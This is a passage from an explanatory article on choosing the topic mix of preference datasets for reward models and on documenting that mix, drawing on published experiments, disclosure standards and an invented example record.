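| Without code | 53.6 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Without mathematics | 54.4 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 77.3 |
| Without instruction following | 50.3 | 66.3 | 48.3 | 75.2 |
| Extra code | 51.1 | 65.9 | 51.7 | 76.0 |
| Extra mathematics | 53.3 | 66.4 | 66.7 | 78.4 |

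The topic of the prompts poorly predicted which skill would improve. Adding code lowered the coding score by almost 17 points, adding mathematics slightly lowered the mathematics score, and removing mathematics made no real difference to it. Removing the instruction-following prompts lowered the coding score far more than removing the code did.

Some of this may come from an erratic benchmark. The coding test in the table accounts for more than half of the drop in the average, both in the mix with extra code and in the mix without instruction following. The score on that test also fell to 51.0 when the team removed the safety prompts, which have no obvious connection to programming. On a second coding test, extra code raised the score from 17.0 to 18.0.

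Ettinger and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the contrast between the two responses, which doesn't always follow the prompt's topic. A reward model learns little from a thousand coding prompts if both programs in each pair are equally good. In a separate experiment, the team always included some responses from weaker models and used the worst response as the rejected one. This raised the average from 55.4 to 57.4 without changing the topics.

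For the final dataset, the team designed nine candidate mixes based on what it had learned, and these did better than near-uniform sampling. It chose among them by testing, since it had found no systematic way to calculate the best proportions. The best amount of data also varied by skill. Scores on a chat test and a logic test stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 comparisons, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising.

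Filtering a dataset for quality can accidentally skew its mix of prompts. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, combined five public preference datasets and kept only well-written prompts for which a separate reward model agreed with the recorded preference. Models trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs did slightly better overall than those trained on TuluDPO, the best of the five, but worse at coding and following instructions. The filter had removed many ordinary requests for information and many reasoning tasks.

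The team then added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, followed by 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning, for which it accepted prompts of average quality. With a Llama model, the results were:

| Dataset | Overall score | Coding (HumanEval) | Grade-school mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 67.2 | 79.5 | 80.4 |
| Filtered, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 65.6 | 80.0 | 79.4 |
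| With mathematics and code added | 55.4 | 68.1 | 80.9 | 80.2 |
| With 3,000 more pairs | 56.0 | 69.1 | 82.5 | 81.1 |

The last 3,000 pairs made up less than 2% of the data, but performance improved in coding and mathematics as well as instruction following. This looks like transfer between tasks. To confirm it, Djuhera and colleagues would have had to add 3,000 randomly chosen pairs to another copy of the dataset and compare the results.

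### Whether size can replace balance

Collecting more comparisons brings diminishing returns, which makes it harder to avoid these choices by collecting enough for every topic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF, found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so each doubling adds about the same small amount. This pattern was more predictable for the helpfulness comparisons alone than when the training data also included attempts to provoke harmful answers.

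More data also helps some judgements more than others. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preferences from public forums. The models got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers as the data grew, and the larger ones improved on questions with definite answers. Subjective preferences showed no such trend. A team should therefore expect the least from larger datasets or models alone in creative writing and personal advice.

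*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest collection with detailed experiments, 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. The researchers kept 26 million after checking. In tests on an early version, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the first reward model, which had used a small, carefully chosen dataset, but checked data kept helping as it grew. About 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of that version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

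The resulting 8B model outscored its 8B predecessor in all six categories of RewardBench 2. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 66.2% on precise instructions, from 69.9% to 84.6% on factual accuracy and from 93.3% to 96.7% on safety. So a very large, well-checked collection can improve many domains at once. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues report no experiment that varies the topics while keeping the size fixed, so it is unclear whether a more balanced collection would have needed fewer pairs. The forty public sources may also share the same gaps.

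In their tests of human checking, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points from a baseline of 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also got a description of the task and guidelines written for each pair, and 3.2 points when they followed a full protocol and could use search engines and other tools. A team with a small budget may therefore gain more by helping its annotators judge medical answers well than by buying more medical comparisons.

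### Letting the model's errors guide collection

In active learning, the team trains a reward model on the comparisons it has, uses the model to find new ones that should be informative, pays to have them labeled, and repeats. Liu, Shi and Sun describe this as an experimental design that adapts as results arrive. They note that the team can choose annotators in the same way, by asking those whose expertise should help most.

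The Skywork team used a version of this to find the model's weak spots. For each human-checked pair, it calculated the probability p that the reward model gave to the correct choice, then retrieved similar pairs from its unchecked pool for labeling. It retrieved up to eight pairs if the model was wrong, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if the model was right, so a p of 0.6 led to four new pairs and a p of 0.9 led to one. The dataset therefore grew fastest on topics where the model often erred, without anyone setting quotas. But the method can only find errors in domains that the human-checked pairs cover, so it would miss the model's mistakes about pensions if none of those pairs were about pensions.

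Most active methods choose responses rather than topics. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) selects which responses to compare for each prompt, and reward models trained on its datasets were better than those trained on pairs chosen by fixed rules. It leaves the selection of prompts to future work. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that one method of choosing pairs worked best when labels were scarce and another when they were almost unlimited.

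Evaluations of active learning also tend to stay within one dataset. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for instance, tested whether its reward models could pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts from HH-RLHF. Such a test can show that a method saves labels, but not that it chooses the right topics.

Like training for the worst domain, active learning can focus too much on pairs that people disagree about, because that disagreement can make the model uncertain. Without limits, it might select poetry pairs for comparisons that were meant to cover medicine. It is safer to set the number of comparisons for each domain first, then let the model choose pairs within each domain.

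### A procedure for a team

These results support a cautious approach, in which the formulas provide a starting point and tests decide the final mix. With the $100,000 budget and three domains from the earlier example, a team could proceed as follows:

1. **Set the target.** Write down each domain's weight, including any extra weight for serious errors, and who chose it. Doing this before the pilot makes it harder to adjust the target to flatter the results.
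2. **Check the pool.** Look for each domain in the source of prompts. If a domain is absent, find another source or commission prompts.
3. **Run a pilot in each domain.** Collect 200 comparisons per domain, half for testing and half for training, with several annotators per comparison. At the prices above, this costs $14,000 if the price covers all the annotators. It shows the true cost, the current reward model's accuracy (to within eight to ten points) and how often annotators agree.
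4. **Look for room to improve.** Low accuracy with high agreement means that new comparisons should help. If both are low, the team should first examine its instructions and the choice of annotators.
5. **Check for transfer.** Add each domain's training comparisons in turn and test the model on every domain. Only large effects will be visible. Connectivity, which needs no labels, can help identify responses that are too similar to teach much.
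6. **Calculate a first allocation.** Reserve a few hundred comparisons for each domain, then divide the rest by target weight and cost, with adjustments for any clear transfer.
7. **Collect in batches.** Spend about a quarter of the remaining money, retrain, and move money away from domains that have stopped improving. Draw the test comparisons at random within each domain, because comparisons chosen for their difficulty would make the model look worse than it is.
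8. **Compare mixes of the same size.** Train on the chosen mix, on one that matches the target's shares and on an equal split. If the differences are within the margin of error, the simplest mix is good enough.

The team shouldn't use the pilot to fine-tune the allocation, because the estimated best mix can vary widely from one pilot to another. Rolf and colleagues simulated such a pilot with book reviews, using 2,500 from each of two genres to estimate the best mix for a larger dataset. On average, the estimated mix led to a lower error in whichever genre had the higher error than either an equal split or the population's shares did, and the overall error was no higher. But when they repeated the pilot ten times, the recommended share of one genre in a new dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%.

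## What should a dataset's documentation say about its topics?

A team that follows such a procedure learns things about its dataset that later users can't recover from the comparisons alone. For example, a dataset might contain no questions about pensions. If the prompt pool had none, the user needs another source of prompts. If the pool had some but the team drew too few prompts to include any, the user can draw more from the same pool. If a filter removed them, the user needs to see the filtering rule.

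### What existing standards ask for

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues adapted an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves and what it is for. Their datasheet is a set of questions that a dataset's creators answer in prose. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) sets rules for pollsters in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). In the EU, developers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

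| What a later user needs | Datasheets | AAPOR | EU template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | Purpose and suitable uses | Rules that define the population | No |
| Frame | The larger set, and whether the sample represents it | Lists or sources, with gaps for probability samples | Names of large public datasets, general descriptions of most others |
| Selection | Strategy and probabilities | Probability or volunteer sample, quotas | General approach, for parts of large public datasets |
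| Filtering | What the creators removed, and whether they kept the originals | Exclusions and quality checks | Illegal content and copyright opt-outs |
| Topic shares | No | Coding scheme, subgroup sizes on request | Types of content, without shares |
| Annotators and rules | Who took part and their pay | Instructions, number of coders, agreement | No specific question |
| Accuracy by domain | No | No | No |

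A team that fully answered the datasheet questions would cover much of the list. But Gebru and colleagues ask for a breakdown by groups of people, such as ages or genders, so a datasheet can be complete without mentioning topics. They advise creators to read all the questions before collecting anything, while plans can still change. They also oppose automating the answers, because they want creators to think about their choices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter a registry without a datasheet.

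Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, a form of documentation for language data, in 2018. Gebru and colleagues cite their point that it may be worth recording the native language or socioeconomic status of the people who label the data. For example, researchers could discover that reward models did worse on less educated participants in Community Alignment only because the dataset recorded education.

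AAPOR's rules can apply to prompts as well as people, since a study's population can consist of blog posts or news broadcasts. Researchers must say which variables they used for weighting and where the target figures came from, or state that they didn't weight the data. If people coded the content, researchers must report the number of coders and any measure of their agreement. They must also disclose what they used AI for and how they checked it, which would matter for a dataset such as UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the choices.

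Dataset creators should describe the parts of the population their data doesn't cover, even though AAPOR requires this only for probability samples, in which people have a known chance of selection. Most preference datasets start from volunteers or from chats that people chose to share, so the rule wouldn't apply to them.

### Does the EU template reach preference data?

On paper, the European Commission requires the summary to cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Feedback from AI models belongs in the section on synthetic data, where the developer names the models that produced it. Data that people labeled for the developer belongs under "other sources of data", where the developer writes a narrative description. A sentence saying that paid workers compared different answers to users' prompts might be enough, because the Commission explicitly doesn't require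 the exact mix of sources.

Developers can train on a public preference dataset without naming it, because they have to list a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text, that they trained on. If a developer's public text datasets contained 1 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 30 billion. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons, which would total about 0.2 billion tokens even at a generous 5,000 tokens each. The developer could include it in a general description of its smaller datasets.

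The Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It also hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse the training data was. The form requires too little information about preference data for them to judge its diversity.

### Audits of published summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored the five summaries they could find in January 2026 against 242 criteria. Commissioned preference data belongs under synthetic and other data, which 28 of the criteria covered. Three summaries scored 100% for transparency in that part, HuggingFace's SmolLM3 scored 60%, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 9%. But the scoring skips questions that don't apply, so a developer that reports no such data can also get 100%.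 The narrative answers varied so much in form that they were hard to compare.

Many more developers have since published summaries. In early December 2026, the same research group's tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. Most large developers had grades of C or D. In the lab's evaluations *GPT-5.5* and *Claude Opus 5*, OpenAI's model scored 93% for transparency about synthetic and other data, and Anthropic's scored 51%.

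A high score still doesn't imply useful detail about topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the text in terms such as "general web content" and "source code". The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stronger enforcement may improve the answers, but it can't require answers to questions that aren't on the form.

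Stanford CRFM, a university center, scores AI developers on openness. One indicator in its *Anthropic Transparency Report* covers how a developer acquired its data, and human preference annotations count as a method. From this, a reader would learn that a developer collected comparisons, but not what the comparisons were about. No published audit appears to score how well developers describe the topics of their preference data.

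### What three preference datasets report

HelpSteer3-Preference's documentation covers most of the list. Wang and colleagues describe the two pools, the groups they sampled from, the filtering rules, the annotators' qualifications and the rating instructions. They also report how reward models trained on different parts of the dataset performed in each category of a public test. Later users can therefore reweight the four parts or the individual languages.

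The General part is harder to correct. It holds 46% of the comparisons, and the released records have no finer topic label, so someone interested in tenancy law would have to classify the prompts first. WildChat is public, so that person could classify the pool in the same way and see which topics became less common after selection. The release doesn't show how many pairs the disagreement filter removed from each topic, and only the team can count them.

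LMArena's 140K release tags code and mathematics, so users of the dataset can correct for the large share of programming, but it doesn't label the full range of topics. Software developers also appear to be overrepresented among the voters, and users can't reweight the votes to correct for this because the site didn't record voters' occupations.

PRISM's main strength is documenting what LMArena documents least well. It links conversations to information about the participant, and it records whether the participant was asked to choose any subject, a personal one or a controversial one. A developer who wants fewer arguments about politics can leave out the conversations where a controversial subject was requested. But the participants wrote their own prompts, so there is no larger pool of prompts to compare their topics with, and 30% of the opening prompts have no topic in the published clustering.

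When data is unreleased, like the comparisons behind Llama 3, outsiders have only the documentation. Meta puts 82% of those comparisons in one category, "general English", which outsiders can't break down by topic without the data.

### A model record

The following record is for an invented dataset of 20,000 comparisons in four domains. The first part gives the figures for each domain:

| | Everyday advice | Programming | Health | Law |
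|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the pool | 500,000 | 400,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of selection | 2% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Prompts drawn | 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 2,500 |
| Left after safety filter | 9,900 | 5,900 | 4,500 | 2,450 |
| Left after disagreement filter | 9,000 | 5,500 | 3,500 | 2,000 |
| Share of dataset | 45% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 10% |
| Share of target | 60% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
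| Annotators | 300 crowd workers | 60 programmers | 25 doctors and nurses | 15 lawyers |
| Reward model accuracy, 300 test comparisons each | 81% | 84% | 78% | 66% |

The second part explains where the figures came from, with the use that each entry has for someone else:

| Entry | Record | What a later user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Adults' English text prompts to a general chatbot, estimated from 5,000 unfiltered prompts in March 2026 | Substitute another target and recalculate the weights |
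| Frame | Chats that users chose to share, January to March 2026, without company accounts or images | Identify prompts that need new collection because no weight can supply them |
| Selection | Random within each domain | Undo the oversampling by weighting each comparison by 1 / chance of selection |
| Filtering | Counts above, with the rules and the software version | Estimate how far the filters could have distorted the accuracy |
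| Topic labels | One label per conversation, from a named model with written definitions; people checked 1,000 | Relabel the prompts or correct the shares for mistakes |
| Responses | Six named models; preferred answers 18% longer in programming, 4% to 6% elsewhere | Look for a length shortcut, especially in programming |
| Annotation rules | Three annotators per pair; programmers also judged comments and style | Set aside programming pairs if only correctness matters |

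Suppose a helpline wants to use the reward model, and half its questions are about health and half about law. Its developer can estimate the model's accuracy as 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × 66, or 72%, without running the model.

The filtering counts let the developer see that 78% may be too optimistic. The team removed 2,500 of the 6,000 health prompts it drew, or 42%. If the reward model could only guess on those, its accuracy on all the health prompts would be 0.58 × 78 + 0.42 × 50, or about 66%.

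The annotation rules should include screenshots, because the layout of a task can change the answers. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which labelers marked more tweets as hateful or offensive when the two questions appeared on separate screens. In another study, labelers flagged tweets less often later in the task. Recording the order of the comparisons would let later users check for a similar drift, which matters most if annotators worked through one topic at a time.

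### Objections

A company may not want competitors to see its mix of topics. Pollsters have long dealt with similar worries. In the questions and answers published with its *Disclosure Standards*, AAPOR allows firms to describe proprietary methods in general terms, for example by saying that a private formula weighted the results by likelihood of voting. A developer could likewise round its topic shares to the nearest five percentage points. A domain listed at 10% could then make up anywhere from 7.5% to 12.5% of the dataset, so for a target share of 20%, the correct weight could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.7. A rough correction is still usually better than none.

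Openness may also help a company's reputation. Eckman and colleagues note that polling firms in AAPOR's Transparency Initiative, which began in 2014, have been more accurate than other firms. They interpret willingness to disclose as a sign of quality, so joining wouldn't necessarily improve a bad pollster.

Lawyers may also object, since a datasheet can expose a company to legal risk, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge. When they tested their questions at two technology companies, teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones if these were in a separate section. Gebru and colleagues therefore spread those questions across the other sections and asked for facts rather than legal judgments. Topic counts are such facts, and most are harmless to disclose.

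Privacy is a better reason to leave something out. If a record lists one cardiologist from a small country, colleagues may be able to identify them. AAPOR tells researchers to consider whether readily available AI tools could identify participants. A team can merge small groups in the public record and let approved researchers see the details. In the invented dataset, the team shouldn't divide the 15 lawyers further by age and country, even though leaving out those details prevents some corrections. The number of prompts in a broad domain rarely identifies anyone.

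Topic labels are unstable, as the two estimates of health's share of ChatGPT conversations showed. But a record of how often the labels are wrong makes it possible to correct the shares:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the classifier finds 80% of the legal prompts and wrongly labels 4% of the others as legal. A measured share of 10% then corresponds to a true share of (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04), or 7.9%. The error rates have to be measured on prompts like those in the dataset, since a classifier may confuse law with tax more often than with cooking. The correction doesn't determine what should count as law, so the team also has to publish its definitions.

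Finally, people may not write or read these records. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of 32,111 pages of model documentation on HuggingFace, a site for sharing models and datasets. The analysis found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, the equivalent of a datasheet for a trained model. Even legally required documents can be hard to find. In *Enforcement day is here!* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab reports that it found some developers' summaries almost by accident, and that OpenAI's was on a general help page.

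Developers can store each comparison's domain, chance of selection and annotator group as columns in the data file, so that a training program can calculate weights from them even if the person running it never reads the documentation. A program can also count the prompts left after each filter. The dataset's creators should still explain the choices behind it in their own words, since Gebru and colleagues' objection to automation applies to those choices.
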